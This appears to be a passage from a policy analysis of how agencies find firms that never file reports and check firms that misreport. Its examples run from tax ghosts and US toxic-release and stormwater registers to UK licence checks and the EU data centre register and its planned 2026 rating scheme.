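Erard and Ho attributed about 82% of the tax that ghosts owed to those whom an intensive search could locate. That share may be too high. They estimated what the other ghosts owed from the located ones, giving more weight to those who resembled the missing ghosts in age, marital status and tax records. Someone who had deliberately hidden a large income could match a located ghost on all of these and still owe far more.

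### Choosing between nonfiling and false filing

A simpler example shows how enforcement against one violation can encourage the other. Suppose that honest filing costs a firm 100. False filing costs 30 plus a 10% chance of a 400 fine, for an average cost of 70. Nonfiling carries only a 5% chance of a 1,000 fine, for an average cost of 50. The firm therefore stays off the register. The table shows what happens if the agency discovers nonfilers more often, checks filings more often, or does both.

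| Chance of discovery | Honest filing | False filing | Nonfiling | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfilers 5%, false filers 10% | 100 | 70 | 50 | Nonfiling |
| Nonfilers 12%, false filers 10% | 100 | 70 | 120 | False filing |
| Nonfilers 5%, false filers 20% | 100 | 110 | 50 | Nonfiling |
| Nonfilers 12%, false filers 20% | 100 | 110 | 120 | Honest filing |

The firm switches from nonfiling to false filing once the chance of discovering nonfilers passes 7%. It files honestly only if that chance exceeds 10% and the chance of discovering a false filing exceeds 17.5%.

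The register still improves when firms switch from not filing to filing falsely. Suppose that 100 such firms emit 10 tonnes each but report only three tonnes each when they file. If they all switch, coverage by count rises from zero to 100%. Nonfilers' emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to zero, while net understatement by filers rises from zero to 700 tonnes. Misreporting has increased, but the register is missing 300 fewer tonnes, and the agency now has the firms' names and addresses.

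Checking filings more closely can lead some firms to stop filing. If a nonfiler has an 8% chance of being discovered, not filing has an expected cost of 80, while filing falsely has an expected cost of 70 and is the cheapest option. Raising the chance of discovering a false filing from 10% to 15% increases the expected cost of filing falsely to 90. Not filing is then the cheapest option, so the firm disappears from the register.

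*Auditing with 'ghosts'* (Cowell and Gordon, 1996) models sales tax evasion by firms that can make all their sales legally, hide some of them, or hide all of them and become ghosts. The tax authority can audit firms at random, or use a cut-off rule under which it audits every firm that reports sales below a certain amount and none that report more. Although a cut-off rule concentrates audits on suspicious returns, a *Discussion* of the chapter in the same volume (edited by Fiorentini and Peltzman, 1996) explains that random audits can do better once firms are able to become ghosts. This is probably because a small firm that expects to be audited for certain if it reports its sales has more to gain by reporting nothing.

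The numerical example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the firm knows the law and the chances of discovery, so the example doesn't apply to uninformed nonfilers, who may have been the most common kind in Minnesota. If 60 of 100 nonfilers have never heard of the registry, only the other 40 can respond to a higher risk of discovery, and some of the 60 may file honestly once someone tells them about it. The second is that the firm cares only about average cost. A cautious firm might file falsely from the start, because the most it could lose is 430, compared with 1,000 if it didn't file.

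The example also leaves out earlier years, which the authority may ask about when someone files for the first time. Erard and Ho point out that US law put no time limit on back taxes and civil penalties for nonfilers, whereas filers were generally safe after three years. If filing for the first time added a 6% chance of a 1,000 fine for earlier years, false filing would cost 130 and honest filing 160. Nonfiling would remain cheapest even with a 12% chance of discovery.

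Filing behaviour is persistent in practice. Erard and Ho found that having filed the year before raised the probability of filing by 34 percentage points for an average person and by 60 points for someone with the average characteristics of a ghost. They inferred that a ghost who enters the system will probably stay. Erard and colleagues also found strong persistence in data for 2001 to 2013, but one-off financial incentives raised filing only temporarily.

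### Evidence of a shift

The closest evidence that pressure on nonfilers can lead to uninformative filings comes from Rwanda. The country penalises failure to file, and its tax authority encouraged people with nothing to declare to file zero returns. Among companies that had to provide full accounts, 57% of returns were zero, compared with 11% among those under simplified rules. Mascagni and colleagues suggest that some taxpayers file zeros to avoid both the paperwork and the penalty. If businesses with no income explained all the zeros, zeros should be at least as common under the simplified rules, which are meant for smaller firms. The trial does not show how many of the zeros were false.

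Kenya's tax authority has tried to check returns that declare no income before accepting them. In January 2026 it suspended these filings until the end of March, according to *'We are coming for you,' Why KRA has suspended nil tax filings* (Kipruto, 2026). It planned to use employment, invoice, customs and other records to fill in returns in advance. Those records could expose a trader who imports goods and declares no income, but a business that deals only in cash would leave much less evidence.

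Experiments with inspectors give stronger evidence on nonfiling itself. VoxDev reports that Andrade and colleagues (2014) sent municipal inspectors to randomly chosen firms in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. A visit made a firm 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to register but had no effect on neighbouring firms. Registration does not show whether the firms then reported truthfully, so this result cannot establish whether they shifted from nonfiling to misreporting.

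Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, modelled Brazilian firms that can either stay unregistered or register and employ some workers off the books. In his simulations, policy changes did not always move the number of unregistered firms and the number of unregistered workers in the same direction, so a policy that brings firms onto the register can leave more workers unregistered. The model was fitted to Brazilian data, but the simulations show only that such a shift is plausible, not that one took place.

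Evidence on the opposite shift, from false filing to disappearance, is more limited. For the 1992 tax year, Italy required small businesses to report at least a minimum income and pay tax on it. Businesses that had earned less had to prove it through a long bureaucratic procedure. The *Discussion* of Cowell and Gordon's chapter cites this as support for the view that firms become ghosts in response to audit policy, but one country's experience can't isolate the effect of the rule. In Mexico, Samaniego de la Parra and Bujanda (2024) used nearly half a million random workplace inspections to study the effect of making it costlier for registered firms to employ unregistered workers. VoxDev reports a large fall in the inspected firms' formal employment. This shows that pressure on filers can backfire, but not that it turned firms into ghosts, because a firm can lose formal jobs and stay on the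 register.

The best-measured shift took place entirely within filed returns. *Dodging the Taxman* examined how firms in Ecuador responded when the tax authority notified them that their reported revenue was too low. For each extra dollar of revenue they then reported, they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, so their taxable profit rose by only about four cents. The authority had outside evidence of the firms' revenue but could not check their costs as easily.

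## Dividing effort between finding nonfilers and checking filings

An agency with a fixed number of inspectors has to divide their visits between looking for nonfilers and checking filings. In the early years of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the EPA's regional offices strongly favoured looking for nonfilers. Peach told the Senate that the offices had reviewed data quality at only 27 of more than 19,000 reporting facilities. He found this understandable given how few inspectors the agency had, but he recommended both a better strategy for identifying nonfilers and more verification of filings, especially of emissions estimates.

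According to GAO's follow-up notes, the EPA later issued guidance on targeting nonreporters and planned to concentrate on four regions already using its targeting system. It also trained inspectors to check data quality, sent plants notices about errors that software could detect, and began a survey of how accurate plants' estimates were.

### The case for each

The EPA's preference made sense while at least 10,000 plants were missing. A filer that makes a mistake usually reports something, whereas a nonfiler's emissions are missing entirely. Software can flag suspicious figures only on forms that plants have sent. Persuading a plant to file once may also lead it to file for several years, though trials with taxpayers have had mixed results on whether the effect lasts.

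When inspectors check filings, on the other hand, they know where to go, nearly every plant they visit has a duty to report, and they can start with the largest emitters. The EPA's few reviews found problems, including missing forms for some chemicals and emissions estimates that were too high or too low. Some of these were probably honest mistakes. Peach explained that a chemical's trade name can differ from its generic name, and that some plants could not get accurate information from suppliers about what a product contained. Once the agency discovers a mistake like this, clearer guidance could prevent it at many plants.

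In its 2017 response to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the EPA office that runs the accident-plan programme argued that following up leads took staff away from inspecting plants already known to be high-risk. This objection is strong because only four of the 563 leads in the office's latest search had so far proved real. However, it concerns safety inspections, which can prevent an accident, rather than checks on reported figures.

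In a 1993 audit, GAO found support for both checking filings and finding nonfilers. The EPA's wastewater and hazardous waste programmes lacked adequate controls to detect error or fraud in sampling data. Some states had also found small facilities that had never applied for a permit and were harming the environment or could have harmed it.

### A decision rule

A simple rule is to compare how much of what is missing from the register, such as tonnes of emissions, each kind of visit is likely to find.

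**Expected find per visit = share of visits that uncover a violation × average quantity each violator hides**

In an invented example, 4% of leads are nonfilers with 50 unreported units each, and 20% of filers understate by 10 units each. A hundred visits to leads would uncover four nonfilers and 200 units, while a hundred checks on filers would uncover 20 misreporters and also 200 units. Both methods yield two units per visit or check, but checks catch five times as many violators. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the comparison.

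| What changes | Units per visit to a lead | Units per check on a filer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A third of leads are real | 17 | 2 |
| Nonfilers hide only 5 units each | 0.2 | 2 |
| Misreporters hide 25 units each | 2 | 5 |
| Office staff screen the leads first | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong addresses double the cost of a lead | 1 | 2 |
| Only one in six nonfilers found goes on to file | 0.3 | 2 |

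A yield of one in three is realistic for some programmes. In the Californian stormwater study, at least a third of the candidate manufacturers that had not filed were probably real nonfilers. But the missing entities may be small, as they tended to be in Minnesota, and then even a high yield adds little.

The screening row assumes that office staff can rule out 70 of every 100 leads for the cost of ten visits, without dismissing any real nonfilers. The agency then finds the same 200 units for the cost of 40 visits instead of 100.

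The last row reflects a problem the EPA had around 1990. By March 1990, its regions had identified 403 nonreporters but had issued only 209 civil complaints. They had resolved 68 of those complaints, or about one for every six nonreporters identified. Some of the other nonreporters may have filed anyway, but finding a nonfiler adds nothing to an agency's register unless the nonfiler then submits a report.

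The rule counts only missing quantities, so it gives no credit for correcting overstated emissions. An agency that cares about the accuracy of each plant's figures should count overstatements as well as understatements.

Averages can also mislead, because a sensible agency follows its most promising leads first. Suppose that the yield falls as follows:

| | Units per visit to a lead | Units per check on a filer |
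|---|---|---|
| First 20 visits | 5 | 4 |
| Next 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Next 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Next 20 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Last 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agency with 100 visits finds 230 units if it uses them all to follow leads or all to check filings, but 340 if it makes 40 visits of each kind and uses the last 20 for either. The useful comparison is therefore between what the next visit of each kind would find. This supports Peach's request for more checking, since 27 reviews can hardly have covered all of the most suspicious of 19,000 filings.

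### Deterrence and measurement

A visit can also affect later compliance. HMRC, the UK tax authority, counts the estimated effect of its past compliance work on taxpayers' current compliance as part of its results. If each check in the example led ten other filers to each understate by 0.2 units less, the check would be worth four units instead of two.

A similar bonus for pursuing nonfilers is harder to justify. Meiselman (2018) studied letters that Detroit sent to suspected income tax nonfilers in *Ghostbusting in Detroit* and found no effect on neighbours who didn't receive one. The Brazilian inspections of unregistered firms had no effect on neighbouring firms either. Publicity about penalties might reach more people than word of mouth between neighbours, but an agency shouldn't assume a large effect without testing it. Deterrence can also make the register less complete, since closer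 checking may lead some firms to stop filing.

To apply the rule, an agency needs to know how common violations are and how much they hide. Inspectors who visit only suspicious filers learn only about those filers, which biases the estimates. The agency should therefore also send inspectors to some randomly chosen filers and leads, even though these visits will usually find less.

Even if the EPA had chosen the plants at random, 27 reviews would have been too few for this comparison. If five of the 27 had understated their emissions, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 8% to 37%. If finding each misreporter is worth 10 units, a check could be worth from 0.8 to 3.7 units, so the agency couldn't tell whether a check was worth more or less than a two-unit lead. With 40 misreporters in 200 random checks, the range would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.6 units.

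The EPA has visited some plants purely to measure how accurately they report. Its *TRI Data Quality Reports* draw on voluntary, confidential site surveys that checked whether plants had applied the reporting thresholds and calculated their releases correctly. Confidentiality may encourage plants to be open about mistakes, but a plant that is hiding emissions can refuse to take part, so the surveys are better evidence about errors than about fraud.

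Even a random sample can give a badly wrong estimate of the quantity hidden by nonfilers if a few of them hide most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 nonfilers hide one unit each and the other hides 4,901, so the average is still 50. In 200 visits to leads, inspectors would find about eight nonfilers, probably all of them small. They would conclude that a visit yields 0.04 units on average, when the true average is two. An agency that suspects such a pattern should search for large nonfilers separately.

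### Prompts in filing software

Some measures find nonfilers without a staff search. Since the 2016 reporting year, the TRI's filing software has displayed a notice when a plant reports holding more of a chemical than the accident-plan threshold. If a plant reports releases to surface water, the software also checks for a wastewater permit and, if it finds none, reminds the plant of the permit requirement. A plant knows how concentrated its acid is and how much each process holds, so it can rule out most false leads with far less effort than EPA staff can.

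Answering the notice is optional. In early results, most plants said they had filed an accident plan, and some of the others gave reasons why they were exempt. The EPA did not report how many new plans resulted, so these results show that prompts can clear up false leads but not that they reduce nonfiling.

Prompts can't reach firms that file with neither programme, and these are likely to include the firms that know least about environmental law. Prompts also fail when a plant deliberately ignores one or enters a quantity too small to trigger it. The EPA planned to consider whether the prompts could replace the search it runs every three years for missing accident plans. Ending that search would remove a check on plants that ignore the prompts.

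### Licences and transactions

A government can also withhold something an entity wants until the entity files. California took this approach to industrial stormwater permits with Senate Bill 205, which took effect in January 2020. According to the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Senate Bill 205/891*, an industrial business must give its city or county a permit number, an application number or an exemption number before it can obtain or renew a business licence.

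About 10,000 dischargers had enrolled when legislators considered the bill. The California Coastkeeper Alliance, the environmental group that sponsored the bill, argued that tens of thousands more had not, according to the California Assembly Committee on Local Government's *Business licenses* (2019). Three years later, the California Senate Committee on Environmental Quality's *Business licenses* (2022) reported the Alliance's estimate that, as a result of the law, about 2,000 more facilities in Los Angeles County could show that they had enrolled, while roughly 4,000 potentially still could not.

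If all 6,000 had been nonfilers, the law would have reached a third of them in about two years. But the figures come from an organization that was campaigning to extend the law, and they have no comparison group. Some of the 2,000 might have enrolled anyway or may hold exemption numbers, and some of the 4,000 are probably exempt. Even so, 2,000 additions in one county is large compared with 10,000 enrolments statewide, and probably far more than inspectors would find by following up leads one at a time.

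New filers still create work for inspectors. The 2019 analysis estimated that the regional water boards would need two more staff for every 1,000 new enrollees, at about $350,000 a year, to inspect them and ensure that they complied.

The licence check misses firms that operate without a licence and firms in places that don't issue them. Orange, Santa Clara, San Diego and Sonoma counties issued no business licences, according to the California Assembly Committee on Local Government's *Business licenses* (2022). The city of San Diego issued tax certificates instead, and the Alliance complained that some local governments cited such certificates as a reason not to check enrolment. A second law, Senate Bill 891, extended the requirement to equivalent documents from 2023.

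Firms can also avoid the check by misdescribing themselves. Each business chooses its own industry code, which officials use to decide whether it may need a permit. A metal workshop that describes itself as a retail shop might never have to produce a permit number. Others might claim an exemption they are not entitled to. The June 2022 version of Senate Bill 891 required regional boards to spend at least half of the fees from exemption filings on checking whether the exemptions were valid. But one of the two kinds of exemption carries no fee, so it would not help fund these checks.

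In the UK, people must complete a tax check to renew some licences. HMRC's *Tackling the hidden economy* (2025) reports that taxi drivers, private hire drivers and scrap metal dealers had completed more than 475,000 checks since April 2022. This figure doesn't show how many people started paying tax because of the checks, since most may have been paying already. HMRC had forecast that the policy would raise up to £55 million a year, but it made that forecast before the checks began, so it isn't evidence that they worked.

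The UK check applies only to renewals, so it misses first-time applicants. Respondents from the waste industry warned that a fraudulent business could appear and disappear within the three years before its first renewal. Some permits never come up for renewal, and trades such as dog walking need no licence. The government nevertheless plans to extend the checks to waste, animal breeding, boarding and pet sales, and more transport licences.

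Land transactions give the UK more leverage over foreign companies. An overseas company generally can't register a purchase of UK land unless it has joined the Register of Overseas Entities, and the rules also restrict sales, long leases and mortgages by existing owners. The bar on purchases probably explains why Tax Policy Associates found so few recent purchases by unregistered companies.

The restriction has little effect on a company that bought its land years ago and intends to keep it. An investor can also sell the company instead of the land, which leaves the same company as owner in the land register. A false registration also meets the condition, and filings that declare no beneficial owner are more common among recent purchases.

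### Tips

Neighbours, employees and competitors may know about nonfilers that appear on no official list. They can report them more easily if they can see who has filed. California Water Boards' *Industrial General Permit* page describes an online database in which anyone can look up facilities with and without permits. Such a database does not by itself show how many nonfilers are found through tips.

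Tips are most likely to concern places that people can see or smell. They will tend to miss remote sites, activity inside ordinary buildings and firms whose neighbours don't know about the duty to file. A competitor who has paid for a permit has a better reason to report a rival, but may also make a false accusation.

### File-or-explain notices

A file-or-explain notice asks a suspected nonfiler to file or to show why it doesn't have to. Under section 13399.30 of FindLaw's *California Code, Water Code*, regional water boards must make reasonable efforts each year to identify facilities without stormwater permits. A facility that receives a notice has 30 days to apply or to explain its exemption. If the facility doesn't respond, the board sends a second notice. If the facility still hasn't responded 60 days after the first notice, the board must impose penalties.

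The law also requires an annual account of the notices, covering responses, returned mail, site inspections and penalties, according to the California State Water Resources Control Board's *2022 Water Code Section 13399 Enforcement Report*. An agency that keeps such records can calculate how many notices it takes to produce a filing, which is needed to apply the decision rule.

Tax authorities have tested related notices in randomised trials. In Detroit, 3% of suspected nonfilers responded to a basic letter requesting a return, while 10% responded to the most effective letter, which also stated the legal penalty. Meiselman found that enclosing a blank return or stating the recipient's federal income also increased responses, but appealing to civic pride did not. Some of the 90% who did not respond to the penalty letter may have moved away or owed no return.

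Emails in Costa Rica had a larger effect. *Casting a Wider Tax Net* (Brockmeyer, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018) covers registered firms that had missed the deadline for 2014 income tax returns. The tax authority sent some of them an email mentioning audits, business closures and the possible publication of nonfilers' names. One version also gave examples of sales that customers, banks or state bodies had reported, but not totals, which would have told firms how much the authority knew. The table shows the results after 15 weeks for firms that others had reported doing business with.

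| | Filed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Email with warnings | 32.5% | 4.7% |
| Email with warnings and examples of sales | 34.2% | 5.3% |

Among firms without such outside reports, the emails raised filing from 3.9% to about 19%, but fewer than 1% paid anything. The notices therefore improved coverage by count much more than revenue. They were still worthwhile because emails are cheap. New filings can also expose other violations, since the emails produced about 800 extra reports of transactions with other firms, and about 30% of these reports concerned nonfilers or firms that had understated their sales.

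The improvement in Costa Rica lasted into the following two years. In the United States, *Reminders, Recidivism, and Tax Filing*, by Guyton, Manoli and colleagues, found that one-time reminders to lower-income nonfilers raised filing, but only temporarily. Costa Rica's tax authority made its threats credible by following up with calls and visits, and firms kept responding to later messages. This may explain the difference, although the two groups of taxpayers were also very different.

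Notices don't reach anyone whose name or address the agency doesn't have. Costa Rica's trial covered only firms already on the tax register, and fewer than half of the 115,000 nonfilers had an email address on file. Notices also burden exempt firms, which have to explain why they didn't file. In the EPA's regional search for missing accident plans, 77 of the 78 firms that received a letter were exempt.

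Sending notices before visiting firms can make inspectors far more productive. Suppose an agency has 100 leads, of which four are real nonfilers and the other 96 are exempt. Three of the nonfilers don't know about the law and have 10 unreported units each, while the fourth is evading it and has 170. Visiting all 100 firms would uncover an average of two units per visit. If the agency writes to them first, the three uninformed firms file and most of the exempt firms explain why they are exempt. Ten firms don't reply, and if the evader is among them, visiting those ten uncovers an average of 17 units per visit.

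But the evader might reply with a false claim of exemption. Visits to the ten silent firms would then find nothing, and the remaining 170 units would be among the 87 firms that sent explanations. Checking those firms would find just under two units per visit, about the same as if the agency had never sent the letters. About a quarter of the Californian operators who claimed that the stormwater rules didn't apply to them were wrong, so an agency that sends notices should also check a random sample of the exemption claims it receives.

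## Data centres that do not report: the EU register

The EU's register of data centres is young and seems to lack many of the sites that should be on it, as was true of the TRI in 1991. Its individual filings are secret, unlike the TRI's, so outsiders generally can't check it name by name against a list of candidate sites. Most published estimates of its coverage compare one total with another.

### The duty to report

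A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers and the equipment to power and cool them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* requires the operator of any data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report on it every year. Installed IT power demand is the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and covered 2023. Since then the annual deadline has been 15 May.

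Operators report their floor area, energy and water use, renewable energy, reuse of waste heat and data traffic. They file through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to a European database. According to the EUDCA, the European data centre trade association, the duty to report applied from the first deadline even in countries that had not yet properly written the underlying Energy Efficiency Directive into national law. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

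The operator has to file, even if tenants own the servers. Each location needs its own report, but several buildings at one location can count as a single data centre. If a directory lists four such buildings separately, an operator that has correctly filed one report for them will seem to have left out three.

In the first round, an operator who couldn't measure energy or water use for technical reasons could leave those fields blank and explain why. A blank energy field in the 2023 data may therefore be lawful, but in later rounds it is misreporting.

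### Why 35% is not a compliance rate

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analysed the first reporting round in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They counted 770 data centres that had reported, or 35% of the estimated 2,199 in the EU. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, contributed none of the 770. The Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* describes the result as a participation rate of about 36% in a mandatory scheme. Neither the 770 nor the 2,199 is limited to data centres that had to report, so it would be wrong to infer from this description that nearly two-thirds of operators broke the law.

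The study team classed only 608 of the 770 filers as above 500 kW. Some of the others had to report because Germany sets a lower threshold of 300 kW, some apparently volunteered, and some didn't state their size. The 608 is uncertain because the study's table of filers by size has only 597 above 500 kW, with 101 below and 72 of unknown size. The Netherlands accounts for 31 of the 72, and the two tables also give different counts of Dutch filers above 500 kW (39 and 44). If all 72 were above 500 kW, the total would be 669.

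The figure of 2,199 comes largely from Data Center Map, an online directory where operators voluntarily list their sites. The study team added figures from trade associations and other sources. The total includes sites below 500 kW, and the team found no data on how many there are, so it said it could not assess the scheme's success rate more accurately.

The directory also has gaps. It caters mainly to data centres that sell space or services, whose operators want customers to find them. A bank that runs servers for its own use has little reason to advertise them, yet such "enterprise" data centres make up 29% of filers.

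The table shows how much the coverage by count depends on these unknowns.

| Assumption about the 2,199 listed sites | In-scope population | 597 filers | 608 filers | 669 filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are in scope and none are missing | 2,199 | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| Half are in scope and none are missing | 1,100 | 54% | 55% | 61% |
| Half are in scope, but the list misses a third of all in-scope sites | 1,650 | 36% | 37% | 41% |

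The last row comes close to the headline 35% only because its errors roughly cancel out. Coverage could fall outside the range, for example if only a quarter of the listed sites are in scope.

Directories can also include sites that are not yet operating. Fabbri (2026), in *Data centres*, reports that Data Center Map listed nearly 2,800 EU sites in August 2026, of which 2,192 were operating. Most of the rest were planned or under construction. Dividing the number of filers by the number of listed sites would understate coverage by about a fifth.

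Matching names, as Advani and colleagues did with landowners, would resolve some of this uncertainty. The study team couldn't do it because the Commission gave it anonymised filings that showed only each site's country. The team therefore didn't know how many of the 770 filers were among the 2,199 listed sites, so it couldn't calculate the number of nonfilers by subtraction. If 200 of the filers were absent from the directory, for instance, 1,629 listed sites would have no filing, rather than the 1,429 that subtraction gives. The Commission holds the names, so it could run the match itself and use the overlap for a capture–recapture estimate.

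### Germany and the Netherlands

Coverage also depends heavily on the choice of directory. The study team used one total for Germany when explaining its method and another in its results. *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), from the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, compares the second round of Dutch filings with three lists.

| Filers | Source of the total | Data centres listed | Filers as a share |
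|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, first round: 335 | Cloudscene, a commercial directory | 529 | 63% |
| | Study team's own estimate | 456 | 73% |
| Netherlands, second round: 104 | Cloudscene | 289 | 36% |
| | Data Center Map | 194 | 54% |
| | Dutch Data Center Association | 184 | 57% |

The number of Dutch filers rose by 24 between the two rounds, which added 8 to 13 percentage points to coverage, depending on the list. Switching from Cloudscene to the trade association's list adds 21 points with no new filings. A trend measured against one list is therefore more informative than a comparison between countries that uses different lists.

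Comparing the energy that filers report with a national estimate is the best available way to measure what share of the sector's energy use the filings cover. The Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* notes that German filers reported 4.6 TWh for 2023, while a government study put the sector's consumption at 20 TWh in 2024. It infers that the roughly 30% of operators who did not report used about three-quarters of the electricity.

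That inference goes too far, because the 20 TWh also covers "smaller IT installations", many of which have no duty to report. German filers used about 14 GWh each on average. To account for the other 15.4 TWh, the 121 to 194 listed sites without a filing would have to average 79 to 127 GWh, roughly six to nine times as much. The typical missing site would then probably belong in the register's top size class, above 10 MW, which contains only 22 German filers. Some missing sites may well be that large, but it is unlikely that nearly all are.

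Filers leaving the energy field blank explains little of the German gap, because dividing the reported total by the average implies that about 327 of the 335 filers gave a figure. The gap must consist mostly of energy used by nonfilers, energy used by exempt installations and any understatement by filers, and the available figures don't separate the three. If exempt installations used half of the 20 TWh, filers would account for 46% of the in-scope energy instead of 23%.

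Evidence about individual sites is better in the Netherlands, because the government publishes each filing with the confidential parts removed. The Green Web Foundation looked for a filing for Google's large data centre north of Amsterdam, which Google describes on its own website, and found none. This is a much stronger sign of nonfiling than a difference between two totals, although the site could have filed under another company's name. According to the foundation, the research group Leitmotiv found particularly low disclosure among Dutch sites with American or British owners.

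The published Dutch filings are also incomplete. In the second round, 27% of filers, with 48% of the reported floor space, had no published figures for total and IT energy use. Counting only filers with published figures would reduce the 104 to about 76. But a blank can mean either that the operator withheld the figure from the authorities, which is misreporting, or that it reported the figure and claimed confidentiality, which the law allows.

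### What filers got wrong

The study team judged 76.8% of filers "reliable". This figure concerns the quality of the filings that arrived, so it reveals nothing about nonfiling. To calculate it, the team checked whether four ratios fell within plausible ranges:

- **Power density** is installed power divided by the floor area of the computer rooms.
- **Full-load hours** are energy use divided by installed power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result is impossible in an ordinary year.
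- **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is total energy divided by the energy that the IT equipment uses. It can't be below 1.
- **Water usage effectiveness (WUE)** is water use divided by IT energy.

The study describes the test as covering all 770 filers, but its results don't fit that number. Dividing each count of failures by the corresponding failure rate gives the implied number of data centres.

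| Check | Passed | Failures | Implied number of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power density | 88.4% | 80 | 690 |
| Full-load hours | 68.7% | 183 | 585 |
| PUE | 86.1% | 94 | 676 |
| WUE | 93.5% | 42 | 646 |
| **Overall** | **76.8%** | **151** | **651** |

More data centres failed the full-load check (183) than supposedly failed overall (151), so the overall result can't mean that the other filers passed every check. If the four individual counts are right and the base is 770, at most 76% passed all four checks, and only 48% did if no data centre failed more than one. The 76.8% figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common misreporting is.

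The failures include several kinds of problem. The team counted missing values as unreliable, though some were lawfully omitted in the first round. It also noted that extreme values can be correct, for example when a new site is running its cooling system but hardly any servers.

Other failures are clearly mistakes. The average filer reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power, while the median was 1,287 kW. Equipment drawing 17,075 kW all year would use about 150 GWh, but average IT energy use was 15 GWh. The discrepancy could arise if a few operators entered watts instead of kilowatts, since a single 1,000 kW site entered as 1,000,000 kW would raise the average by more than 1,300 kW. The same mistake would put a 300 kW site in the largest size class, so misreporting can also distort the count of filers above the threshold.

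One of the team's simpler checks would usually miss this error. It tested only whether the figure for installed power in kilowatts was smaller than the figure for the year's energy use in kilowatt-hours, and 97.2% of entries passed. A site that entered watts by mistake would still pass if it used an average of at least 11% of its installed power. The full-load check would catch the mistake because the result would be a thousand times too low.

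None of these checks reliably detects deliberate understatement. An operator who halves the true figures for total energy, IT energy and water leaves PUE and WUE unchanged. Full-load hours would also halve, but a figure of 2,000 instead of 4,000 would still be plausible. Detecting this would take outside evidence, such as electricity bills or meter readings from the grid company.

### Why operators did not report

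Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, reports that by the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, three countries had not appointed a representative and operators there could not enter data. Another 21 countries had not passed the national legislation needed for reporting. Only Germany and the Netherlands had laws with penalties for failing to comply.

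According to the technical study, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. The Commission received data for only 18 of an estimated 123 Irish sites. The Irish government replied that no country had managed to supply full information, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. Many operators across the EU also filed late or had technical trouble, especially when uploading reports for several sites at once.

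In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers in space rented from the operator, so the operator may not know what the equipment can do or have the right to disclose it. Some tenants refused contract clauses that would have required them to supply the data. Dietrich also reports that several of the largest cloud companies refused to give data to the database or to their landlords, and told landlords not to report at all on buildings where they were the only tenant. The companies objected mainly to the risk that the data would be published, since the Netherlands had already posted its filings online.

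Dietrich took the Dutch filings as a sign that many companies that run their own data centres did not know what they had to report, and that some may have thought the first deadline had moved to May 2025.

These causes have different effects on the figures:

| What happened | Classification |
|---|---|
| The country had no representative, so operators could not file | Nonfiling, though not the operators' fault |
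| The operator filed, but the national authority had not sent the data on | Already filed |
| Estonia supplied ranges instead of exact figures for three sites, so the study team left them out | Already filed |
| A landlord left a building out at its tenant's request | Nonfiling, if the building is in scope |
| An operator filed but left out required data that its tenants controlled | Misreporting, unless a first-round exception applied |

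Unlike the mostly small TRI nonfilers in Minnesota, the companies that refused to report include some of the largest users of data centres. A building with one large cloud tenant is likely to use far more power than a company's own server hall, so the register could cover a smaller share of total power use than of data centres. However, Dietrich's evidence comes from conversations with operators and trade associations, and he doesn't give the number or size of the buildings left out.

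### Secrecy and later rounds

The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep data on individual sites confidential and to publish only aggregated figures. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* traces this clause to a proposal from Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament have called for the clause's removal.

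For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested the site-level data in all 27 EU countries. They say the Commission has stonewalled them, and they have complained to the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

Secrecy may reassure companies that would otherwise refuse to file, but it also prevents neighbours, competitors and researchers from noticing who is missing. In practice, it did not resolve companies' concerns. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concludes that worries about confidentiality also compromised the second round, which covered 2024.

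### The 2026 rating scheme

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give individual data centres a sustainability label. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels should appear in 2027.

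According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, the European database would generate the labels automatically from operators' reports, with grades from A to G for PUE and WUE. The labels would be public, so outsiders could compare the labelled sites with a directory, but sites that file and receive no label would look like nonfilers.

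The labels could also encourage operators to file. Banks and public bodies may consider them when deciding whom to lend to or buy from, much as Californian cities ask for proof of a stormwater permit. But the July draft would also let smaller data centres and sites still under construction join voluntarily. An analyst would have to exclude these from the count of filers, or coverage would seem to rise even if no nonfiler had begun to report.

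Grades also give operators a new reason to misreport. Suppose a data centre uses 12 GWh, of which 10 GWh goes to IT equipment. Its PUE is 1.2, above the limit of 1.15 for an A. Overstating IT energy by 5% lowers the reported PUE to 1.14 and earns the A, and the study team's range checks would not flag the change. The July draft left audits of reported data for a review due by the end of 2028.

The study team also planned automatic warnings for operators who enter implausible figures. These should catch mistakes such as wrong units with little effort, but they would also show dishonest operators which figures the system accepts.

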